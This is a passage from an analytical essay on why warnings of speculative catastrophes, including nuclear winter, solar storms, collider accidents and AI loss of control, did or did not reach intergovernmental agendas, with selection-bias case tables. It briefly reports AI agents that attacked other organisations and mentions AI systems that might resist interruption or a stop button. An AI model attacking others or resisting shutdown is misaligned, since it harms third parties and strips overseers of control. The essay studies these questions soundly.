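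Some employees risked a good deal of money, which makes marketing a poor explanation for what they did, even if they are wrong about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares, but he could not have known that when he refused. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone.

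The self-interest argument also applies to people who offer reassurance. Licensing would burden the open models that Hugging Face hosts and that Meta was releasing when LeCun addressed the Council. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of his interests must also discount Delangue's and LeCun's reassurances.

### What an outsider can check

Nobody can inspect a chief executive's motives, but several parts of the dispute leave evidence.

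A company that asks for rules in public should not oppose them in private. In June 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union the previous year to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high risk" category of the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous", although he had proposed licensing in his 2023 testimony. Both facts are reasons not to take that testimony at face value. They also fit badly with the theory that he wanted licences to crush his rivals.

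Stopping work costs a company money, so it is a more convincing warning than a speech. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios, and paused more in September, according to the Associated Press. Both pauses came after its agents had attacked other organisations, so fear of lawsuits would have been reason enough to stop. Amodei promised the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. In February of that year, Semafor had reported that Anthropic was dropping a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check whether a promised slowdown had happened.

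Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. He had no product to advertise at the time, though a frightening problem may have helped him recruit people and raise money to solve it.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the technology's immediate harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and ministers have limited time, so catastrophic risks could still crowd out immediate harms on their agendas.

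These checks suggest that the chance of a company warning without real danger is well above zero, and that a professor or an employee who resigns is much less likely to do so. An official could reasonably give professors and resigning employees something like the three-to-one weight in the first column of the table, and companies something closer to the second column. She would still be estimating only what these people believe, and they could all be sincere but mistaken, as Berg largely was about the particular experiments he postponed.

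### Being heard and being obeyed

| Warning | Respectability | Hearing | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | Not at issue; officials were building the bomb | Stimson's staff | None |
| Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Hiroshima had supplied it | Congress; the public | Civilian control in the United States |
| Berg letter and Asilomar, 1974–75 | Gained among biologists at once | NIH, then Congress | National guidelines within two years |
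| Altman and the extinction statement, 2023 | Gained with several governments | US Senate; European and British leaders | None clearly due to the warning |
| Security Council briefing, 2026 | Gained with most speakers, not with Trump | Foreign ministers | None at the meeting |

The biologists got rules because they needed little cooperation from others. They could stop their own experiments, and a single agency could bind most of their American colleagues by attaching conditions to its grants. The physicists needed the United States and the Soviet Union to trust each other, which their expertise could not bring about. AI companies could pause together as the biologists did, but an agreement binding developers in every country would again require rival governments to trust each other. The United States and China did agree to a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Washington announced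 two days after the Council met. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the two governments had discussed such a system before the Council met, so the executives cannot have prompted the idea there.

Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons is the easiest of his suggestions for states to accept. A 1972 treaty already forbids them to make such weapons by any means, so they would give up nothing new. However, the ban would not address loss of control, the danger that had brought the executives to the Council.

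## Survivorship bias in the cases that won attention

Asteroid impact, ozone depletion and pandemics all won intergovernmental attention, which makes them obvious cases to study but also means they can mislead. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from successes because the failures are out of sight. For example, eminent scientists warned about all three dangers, but eminent scientists may also have warned about dozens of others that no diplomat has heard of.

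### A hundred candidate risks

Suppose scientists have warned of 100 possible catastrophes, and 10 have won attention from governments. A researcher studies those ten, finds that nine had a published risk estimate, and advises campaigners to publish one. She has not looked at the other 90, of which 81, the same proportion, also had a published estimate.

| | Won attention | Did not | Success rate |
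|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| No published estimate | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The estimate made no difference. If only 45 of the losers had published one, the success rates would have been 9 in 54 (17 per cent) with an estimate and 1 in 46 (2 per cent) without, and her advice would have been sensible. The ten winners are the same in both cases, so she could not learn from studying them alone whether an estimate helps.

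The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) pointed out in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that a scholar who studies only successes learns what they have in common, which is half the information needed. Her main example was economic growth. Several scholars had noticed that governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico kept tight control of workers while their economies grew fast, and had concluded that the control helped. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for repression of labour and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but 7 per cent in the wider sample, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

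The East Asian result misled people because the whole region was growing unusually fast, so choosing countries by region was nearly the same as choosing them by success. Looking for speculative risks in the records of UN bodies similarly selects for risks that won attention. Charli Carpenter's research on gatekeepers is less prone to this bias because she included weapons that campaigners had not taken up.

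Geddes still thought studies of successes were useful for working out how something happened and for suggesting causes, though not for testing them. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on the same problem by David Collier and James Mahoney, notes that arguments about selection bias can stall over disagreement about the outcome being explained. Asteroid impact has this difficulty because it counts as a success if the outcome is a UN body but a failure if it is a binding duty.

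### Volcanoes and solar storms

Large volcanic eruptions are probably the best comparison with asteroids. Tambora, in Indonesia, killed tens of thousands of people in 1815 and cooled the planet enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following summer. An eruption of that size is a recorded danger, but a super-eruption, at least ten times larger, is speculative because the last one was about 25,000 years ago. In 2005 a working group of the Geological Society of London told the British government that super-eruptions were five to ten times as likely as asteroid impacts with comparable effects. In 2022 two volcanologists, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, wrote in *Nature* that there was a one-in-six chance of an eruption on Tambora's scale this century and that nobody was coordinating preparations for its global effects.

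Volcanoes have even had a focusing event, the modest eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland in April 2010, which led airlines to cancel about 100,000 flights. States already had a network of centres that warn aircraft about ash, set up after a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines over Java in 1982. But they have no equivalent system for the loss of harvests after a large eruption. Few people find volcanoes funny, so ridicule can hardly explain the gap. A likelier reason is that nobody knows how to stop an eruption, and preparation therefore mostly means paying for food reserves that may sit unused for centuries.

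Extreme solar storms have won somewhat more attention. In September 1859 a solar storm, now called the Carrington event, sent currents through telegraph lines and gave operators shocks. A repeat could damage power grids and satellites, and a 2008 report by the US National Research Council cited an estimate of $1 trillion to $2 trillion in losses in the first year. Scientists agree about the mechanism but not the odds, and published estimates of the chance of a repeat in a single decade range from under 2 per cent to 12 per cent.

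A smaller storm in March 1989 cut power to six million people in Quebec for about nine hours. It was sudden, harmful and confined to one place, so it meets Birkland's conditions for a focusing event at least as well as Chelyabinsk does. Yet the UN's space subcommittee did not make space weather a standing agenda item until 2013. In July 2012 an eruption comparable to the one in 1859 crossed Earth's orbit at a point the planet had left about a week earlier, but most people never heard of it.

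### Nuclear winter, twice

In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues argued in *Science* that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and chill much of the planet for months. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, break the argument into a chain of calculations. Researchers must estimate which places the bombs would hit, how much would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, how high it would rise, and how it would spread and cool the surface. They can study individual steps using ordinary fires, but nobody can test the whole chain. Errors can also compound. If each of five steps were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 32.

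Nuclear winter still won attention quickly. Congress held hearings and ordered the Defense Department to assess the research, and the National Research Council published its own study in December 1984, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). Records collected by the National Security Archive show that President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". The Defense Department's 1985 report concluded that the possibility only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war through deterrence, which was already American policy.

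The UN General Assembly asked for a study in December 1985. According to the foreword of the UN's report, the organisation's financial crisis delayed the work by a year, so the Assembly had to ask again. The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter* reported that the Assembly accepted the study without dissent in 1988, and declared the political argument over.

Governments then lost interest. Scouras and his co-authors mainly credit the end of the Cold War, but they also blame impractical policy proposals, scientific uncertainty and the mixing of science with politics. Some of the early predictions had also weakened. Michael MacCracken, who ran models of the global atmosphere, told Retro Report that they showed an effect on the climate but nothing like the one Sagan described. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke did not rise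 high enough, and he later admitted the mistake in a book. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) judge in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* that the consequences of nuclear use have been only incidental to nuclear policy for four decades.

Scientists revived the subject in 2007 with studies of a war between India and Pakistan. Most later models predicted worldwide effects from even a small war, though one from Los Alamos predicted almost none. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports a newer University of Exeter simulation in which a limited nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia cools the northern hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5°C. The simulation starts with five million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it does not address the dispute about how much soot would get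 there.

In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). It has 21 members and will report in 2027 (United Nations, *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*). *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, from the Program on Science and Global Security, traces the idea to efforts that a Princeton research group began in 2015. France, Russia and Britain voted against the panel, the United States abstained, and China voted in favour. France and Britain also reportedly lobbied their NATO allies to vote no, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, from the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. They did not stop the panel, and no state has a veto in the General Assembly.

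The United Nations justified the panel by saying that the risk of nuclear war was higher than at any time since the depths of the Cold War. No sudden event of the kind Birkland describes produced the panel. Better evidence did not settle the matter either. In October 2026 Brian Toon, one of Sagan's four co-authors, was still lecturing on what scientists do not know. The notice for his talk, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), suggests that failed harvests and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but says those deaths are difficult to predict.

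Whether nuclear winter counts as a success depends on when it is judged. A historian would have called it a success in 1988 and a failure in 2020, and would call it a recovery now. Geddes found the same problem in a famous essay on inflation in Chile. Its author ended his account in 1961, after two unusually good years, and concluded that the country was learning to control its prices, but inflation later rose again.

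### Fears about particle colliders

In 1999 a reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether a new particle collider on Long Island might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another unlikely possibility, a "strangelet" that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself. After newspapers picked up the story, the laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety review. They argued that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon with similar or greater energy for billions of years without destroying it.

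CERN, the European physics laboratory, used a similar argument before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Opponents went to court in Hawaii and Strasbourg and failed to stop it. There was almost no evidence for the danger, nearly all recognised authorities rejected it, and no accident had happened anywhere. Governments paid little attention, except through CERN's own council, on which its member states sit. As with grey goo, the people best able to judge the danger also wanted the work to go ahead, but their argument was much stronger than Smalley's.

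Reassurance based on the Earth's survival also suffers from survivorship bias, because nobody could be on a destroyed planet to record the opposite result. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom proposed a way around this in *Nature* in 2005. If physics often destroyed planets, most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early, before such a disaster struck. They used the Earth's fairly late formation to calculate that these disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years.

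### Alarms that proved false

Critics of regulation say that governments often act on dangers that turn out to be imaginary. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency by checking 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm against scientific reviews. The totals for the categories in their full list are as follows.

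| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had ignored another harm from the same source | 7 |
| Remedy might have created a different risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, a maize disease, and swine influenza in 1976. Ozone depletion and global warming, which some critics had listed as false alarms, turned out to be real risks.

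The four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found among 88 cases do not show what share of all warnings are false. Most of the 88 came from a few books that criticise environmental scares, so the figure mainly shows that those critics were often wrong or premature. The definition also keeps the number down. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity was harmless, which is hard to establish for anything. The claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. That exclusion makes sense in a study of regulation, but the vaccine scare is a clear example of a false alarm that won attention. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

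The swine influenza case had all three factors that supposedly overcome ridicule. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a virus resembling the one from 1918, and one of them died. Scientists' theories about influenza cycles seemed to predict a new pandemic at about that time. The experts whom President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated, and the virus never came back. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable given what scientists knew, but the case shows that the same factors can also put a false danger on the agenda.

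James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks most warnings of catastrophe are false. His *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists predicted famines, the population bomb, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse as catastrophes that never happened and that people have mostly forgotten. He accepts only nuclear war as an existential technological danger. Lewis is right that failed predictions of doom are common and that the people who make them seldom face consequences. But he picked his cases because they failed, which is survivorship bias in reverse. He also treats the absence of a disaster as proof that the warning was wrong, although some warnings prompt people to prevent the disaster.

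*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counter-terrorism chief Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, makes nearly the opposite selection. Its first half covers experts whom officials ignored when they correctly predicted disasters such as the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima accident and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's fraud. Clarke and Eddy use these cases to derive questions for spotting the next such expert, about the warning, the person giving it, the critics and the officials who have to decide. They argue that officials sometimes dismiss a disaster because it has never happened before. That is plausible, but the cases cannot show that the questions work, because Clarke and Eddy give no matching set of ignored experts who were wrong. Such people may well have been as stubborn and as sure of their data. The book's second half is more useful for testing the questions, because it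 lists warnings that were still open in 2017, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear winter and AI, which later readers can compare with what happened.

### Eleven cases side by side

The table leaves out AI, and grades each case on the danger that the warning concerned.

| Case | Evidence | Authority | Focusing event | Organised opponents | Cost of remedy | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
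| Asteroid impact | Strong | Strong | Chelyabinsk | None | Low | Dedicated bodies |
| Ozone depletion | Disputed until 1987 | Strong | None before the first treaty | Manufacturers, until 1986 | Moderate | Binding duty |
| Pandemics | Strong | Strong | Repeated outbreaks | Some, mainly since COVID-19 | High | Binding duty |
| Grey goo | Weak | Split | None | Nanotechnology lobby | Low, for a study | None |
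| Atomic weapons, 1945–46 | Strong | Strong | Hiroshima | Armed forces | High | Dedicated body |
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Weak | Strong | None | Biologists, against new laws | Low | None; national rules |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Strong from 2012 | None | States wanting the weapons | High | Dedicated body |
| Large eruptions | Strong | Strong | Iceland, 2010 | None | High | None for global effects |
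| Solar storms | Strong | Strong | Quebec, 1989 | None of note | Moderate | Standing item |
| Nuclear winter | Disputed | Strong but split | None | Three nuclear-armed states | Low, for a study | Dedicated body |
| Collider accidents | Almost none | Against | None | Physicists | High | None outside CERN |

A few cases are enough to refute a claim that some factor is necessary or sufficient. Geddes refuted a theory that military threats from abroad cause revolutions in societies of a certain type. She found eight serious defeats in Latin American countries of that type, and only one was followed by a revolution within twenty years.

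By the same logic, a focusing event is not necessary, because autonomous weapons and nuclear winter each gained a dedicated body without one. Nor is settled evidence necessary. Large eruptions show that strong evidence, respected experts and a dramatic event are not sufficient, even when nobody campaigns against action. Organised opponents sometimes lose, as the chemical companies and the three nuclear powers did.

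Judging by the table, authority is the only one of the three factors that could be necessary. Every danger that won attention had respected people behind it. But only grey goo and colliders lacked clear backing from experts, and both also lacked good evidence, so either lack could explain their failure.

The table can't show how much any factor helps. Of the five cases with a focusing event, three (60 per cent) reached at least a dedicated body, compared with three of the six without one (50 per cent). Reclassifying a single case reverses this small advantage. Officials had already drafted most of the asteroid plan before Chelyabinsk, so asteroids could fairly be counted among the cases without a focusing event. The figures would then be 50 per cent with an event and 57 per cent without. Adding more factors makes the problem worse, because five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways and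 eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. The failures in the table are also famous, and forgotten dangers would probably look different.

### Following a list forward

A better study would begin with a list compiled before the outcomes were known. Alan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, came close to this with health scares. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. Decades later, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid. Warnings from normal research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners, while heavy publicity made no difference. But his method can't explain what wins attention, because every case on Lawless's list had already won some.

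For speculative catastrophes, *The End of the World* (1996) by the philosopher John Leslie would be a good starting list. It covers asteroids, volcanoes, disease, nanotechnology, physics experiments and intelligent machines, and governments had done little about most of these when it appeared. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Write down every danger in the book, including the ones that now look silly.
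2. Grade the evidence, authority, opponents and cost of a remedy for each, using only documents from 1996 or earlier.
3. Record which rung each danger had reached in every later year, along with the dates of any focusing events.
4. Compare the dangers that had a given factor with those that did not.

The graders would know how the famous cases turned out, which could bias their judgement of how good the evidence had looked in 1996. The small number of cases is a bigger problem. If a factor raised the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent, a researcher would need about 60 dangers with the factor and 60 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and Leslie's book has far fewer. The researcher could add dangers from other early lists, or follow the same dangers through the parliaments of twenty countries, although parliaments copy each other and would not count as twenty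 independent tests.

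## Why catastrophic AI risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas before 2023

Leslie's 1996 list of dangers included intelligent machines, but the UN Security Council did not hold a formal meeting on AI until 2023. Governments did write principles, recommendations and draft laws about AI between 2016 and 2021, but nearly all of these documents left out the possibility that people might lose control of it.

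### What the documents contain

The fullest discussion is in a national document, a National Science and Technology Council report that the Obama White House published in October 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described machines that design ever better machines until humans are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

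The committee's first reason was that it agreed with private-sector experts that general AI, meaning a system as capable as a person at every mental task, was at least decades away. Its second reason was that governments should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It thought they should fix the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and pay for some research on later ones.

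The second reason is convincing for research, which is useful even if the fears are unfounded. It is less convincing for an agreement between states to limit dangerous systems, because such an agreement takes years to negotiate and makes sense only if the fears are at least partly justified.

Two intergovernmental texts on AI from before 2023 did not address catastrophic risk directly. In May 2019 the OECD countries adopted principles on AI, including one that systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use or foreseeable misuse. That wording could cover an AI takeover, but it could equally cover an ordinary product fault. In November 2021 UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It advised against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines and warned that AI might in the long term challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency". This warning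 was about human dignity and did not extend to human survival.

In the European Union, an expert group advising the Commission mentioned superintelligence in a footnote to its April 2019 ethics guidelines, noting that some people considered it a long-term concern and many others thought it unrealistic. The Commission's proposed AI law of April 2021 concentrated on uses such as social scoring, hiring and policing. It required that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, but did not address the possibility that a system might try to prevent this.

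AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* claims that American documents from around 2016 and Commission documents from around 2021 never list societal collapse among AI's risks. The White House report is an exception, though it mentions extinction only to set it aside.

The most revealing omission is in the UN Secretary-General's *Our Common Agenda*, published in September 2021. Moorhouse and Balwit (2021) note in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* that António Guterres openly used the phrase "existential risk" and called for better ways to manage extreme dangers, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and nuclear events. He discussed AI separately, under digital cooperation, and suggested regulation to keep it "aligned with shared global values". Embarrassment evidently did not stop his office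 from discussing the end of humanity, but it did not connect that subject with AI.

Boyd and Wilson had measured the wider neglect a year earlier in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020). They searched the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online document collection, for discussions of existential risk. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 concerned either other dangers or existential risk in general. They wanted the UN to take up AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes much as it had nuclear war and asteroids.

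This kind of count depends on vocabulary, so it may miss a delegate who warned of uncontrollable machines in other words. The total is also tiny for such a large collection. The UN was neglecting nearly all of these dangers, including several that nobody laughs at, which makes an explanation that applies only to AI less plausible.

### A briefing in New York

On 7 October 2015, Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke about AI at UN headquarters. Georgia's mission organised the meeting with UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice. It was a side event, so states did not debate the subject or decide anything. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

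Most attendees had presumably come for the meeting's main subject, how countries should prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015), posted a week later, includes a recording in which Tegmark starts speaking almost two hours in and Bostrom follows 20 minutes later. UNICRI's published account doesn't name either speaker or mention extinction. It presents AI mainly as something terrorists might use to deliver CBRN materials.

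Some supporters thought the UN talks were a breakthrough. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN* was amazed that "the global elite" was now taking the problem seriously.

The event had consequences, though not the ones that commenter hoped for. UNICRI already had a new programme on AI and robotics, and it later planned a centre in The Hague. The slides in Beridze (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, show how Irakli Beridze, the programme's head, presented the subject thirteen months after the event. They cover AI's contribution to the UN's development goals, a drone carrying radioactive material that landed on the Japanese prime minister's office, and drones over French nuclear plants. One slide was titled "An Existential Risk?" The speaker from outside the UN that October came from a quantum-computing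 company. The centre later worked largely on policing, including using AI to find images of child abuse.

UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, responded to a warning about superintelligence roughly as its remit would suggest. It kept the part about misuse because it had the staff, contacts and authority to work on that.

Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in September 2019. He asked whether AI would mean helpful robots looking after the elderly or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". A mention in a speech is the weakest form of intergovernmental attention. Two years later, his government said in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The giggle factor would explain why the government joked about the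 danger at the UN but treated it soberly in a domestic policy document, although different people probably wrote the two texts, and Johnson joked about most subjects.

### Who laughed at the time

Plenty of evidence from the time shows that AI experts found the worry comical or childish. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His joke was also an argument about timing, since Mars could become overpopulated one day but nobody has landed there yet.

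The following year, 161 individuals and organisations answered a White House request for views on AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces extracts from several of the responses. MIRI campaigned for work on superintelligence, but it also quoted opponents.

- The main American society of AI researchers, AAAI, wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It blamed the alarm partly on prominent people from other fields.
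- The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery complained about "celebrity non-experts" and scenarios from science fiction. It thought superhuman AI was decades away and might never arrive.
- The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. In fact the usual argument needs only a capable system with the wrong goal.
- The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios were fit for novels and "high-school debate clubs" but had no place when officials discussed policy.

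Only the last of these is much like ridicule. AAAI took safety seriously but disagreed about one scenario, since it also asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that governments consider limiting how fast some systems make decisions.

A respondent from Boeing did tell the White House that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". That October, President Obama said in *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off but that it would be prudent to look out for signs of it. His comments are not remembered as a gaffe, whereas Quayle's remark about asteroids made him a target for humorists. Obama did attribute the worry to Elon Musk and others, and he placed the danger several decades in the future. He may have done this because he feared ridicule, or simply because he thought the danger was remote.

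Journalists often compared AI with its portrayal in films. *White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots* (Mlot, 2016) opened with the lessons of movies about AI created by governments.

The clearest case of an official laughing at the subject comes from just after this period. In spring 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and she could not suppress her laughter. Krueger's *Facing AI Extinction* recounted the exchange soon afterwards. Her reaction shows what a colleague might have faced for raising the subject, but not whether any colleague had wanted to raise it.

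### What people remember now

David Krueger also gives the most detailed retrospective account. He entered machine learning after its breakthroughs of 2012 and later helped start the 2023 statement on extinction. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that open mockery had mostly given way to polite lack of interest by 2016. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said it was cool and described their own work. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult.

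Krueger also writes that when Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's main textbook, began warning about AI in 2013, researchers in the newer field of deep learning dismissed him as a representative of an outdated approach. Russell had enough authority for newspapers and politicians, but apparently not for the specialists a government would consult. By Krueger's account, Yoshua Bengio moved quickly from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing.

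Krueger told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had expected leading experts to explain why he need not worry about catastrophic AI risk, but found that hardly any of them had thought about it. If he was right, most of these experts had dismissed the risk without much thought, and officials who relied on their dismissal had little basis for doing so.

His recollections deserve some caution because he now runs an organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and a story about ridicule is convenient for him, as it was for SETI's supporters. But the statements of 2015 and 2016 support the main points of his account.

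The people who describe ridicule over AI risk are mostly researchers and campaigners, and none of this testimony comes from an official. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, came closest to alleging a gap between private and public views inside government. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he suspected that the White House's science staff knew their report understated AI's importance and wanted to avoid alarming people. He was guessing from outside government, and he proposed a different motive from fear for their own reputations.

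Anonymous surveys are a better measure of researchers' concern. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Almost half thought society should give more priority to research on AI's risks. These answers show more concern than AAAI's submission would suggest, so some researchers may well have been keeping quiet. However, a person can consistently think that superintelligence is far away and that it has a 5 per cent chance of ending badly.

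### Testing the rival explanations

The giggle factor is one of at least seven explanations for why governments were silent about catastrophic AI risk before 2023. These explanations imply different things about what officials were thinking and when they would start paying attention.

| Explanation | Officials' private views | When attention should come |
|---|---|---|
| Giggle factor | Worried but silent | Once enough respected people speak |
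| Experts doubted any near danger | Unworried, like the experts | When experts expect the danger sooner |
| AI systems were weak | Unworried, with nothing to see | When systems become visibly capable |
| Present harms had organised advocates | Perhaps worried, but busy | When catastrophe gains advocates as strong |
| States wanted growth | Perhaps worried, but against restrictions | Talk at any time; rules much later |
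| No body had the mandate | Worried, with nowhere to go | After states create or assign a body |
| Nobody proposed anything | No settled view | When someone brings a proposal |

The lack of a mandate is the easiest explanation to reject as a main cause. Any state could have proposed the subject to the General Assembly, and the Security Council discussed AI in July 2023 without a new mandate. States had also been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty written before such weapons existed. Mandates mattered more for how officials framed the danger, as UNICRI's emphasis on terrorists illustrates. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* notes that only a handful of studies have examined whether the UN is fit to deal with existential risks, so a diplomat worried about such a risk would have had little advice on where to raise it.

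The desire for economic growth is a better explanation for why intergovernmental bodies made no rules on catastrophic AI risk than for why they didn't mention the risk. The Obama administration lost nothing by including a paragraph about extinction in a report that was mostly enthusiastic about AI, and the OECD could have done the same.

Campaigners against present harms could point to real victims and existing laws. In 2016 ProPublica reported that software used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Officials could respond with familiar ideas about discrimination, and much of the Commission's 2021 proposal reads like such a response. Krueger recalls that by 2016 some people already saw talk of superintelligence as a distraction. Concern about present harms explains well why the documents covered those harms, but it explains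 less well why they left out catastrophic AI risk, since *Our Common Agenda* had room for many subjects, including existential risk.

Weak systems and expert doubt are hard to separate as causes, since experts doubted the danger partly because the systems were weak. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) points out that the risk comes mainly from future systems that are more capable and general than existing ones. In 2016, researchers told the White House which signs to look out for. One was a system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all the housework. Another was a single method that worked in areas that had previously needed several. The most commonly mentioned sign was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another.

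By the summer of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples, which at least partly fit the last two signs. Neither the Commission's proposal, published about ten months later, nor the recommendation UNESCO's members adopted in November 2021 mentioned loss of control. Technical progress was therefore not enough by itself to get loss of control into these texts, though the drafters may have started too early to take GPT-3 into account, or may never have heard of it.

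Expert doubt fits the dates better, because average expert opinion hardly changed over these years. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected human-level AI by about 2061, and respondents to its 2022 survey expected it by about 2059. In both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent. An official who consulted a typical expert during this period would have heard that the danger was real but distant, if the expert mentioned it at all.

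The simple version of the giggle factor explains the timing less well. Stephen Hawking, Russell and Tegmark published a joint warning in April 2014. Musk talked about "summoning the demon" that October, and Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book. If officials had only been waiting for respected people to voice concern, as in the threshold model, this should have been enough for some of them. The theory could still be right if they were waiting for fellow officials or for the leaders of deep learning, who were not yet worried in public. But it is difficult to refute if its defenders can always say that officials were waiting for one more respected person.

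The last explanation in the table gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because it is unflattering to the people who were worried. A report on existential risk from Bostrom's own group, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), recommended that diplomats address research on climate engineering, engineered pandemics, and international attention to existential risk in general. None of the three recommendations was specifically about AI. Bostrom's 2016 submission to the White House proposed research topics, such as how to stop a system from resisting interruption. A LessWrong commenter reported that Bostrom had previously said policy could do little for AI at that stage beyond perhaps more funding. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with the report and the submission.

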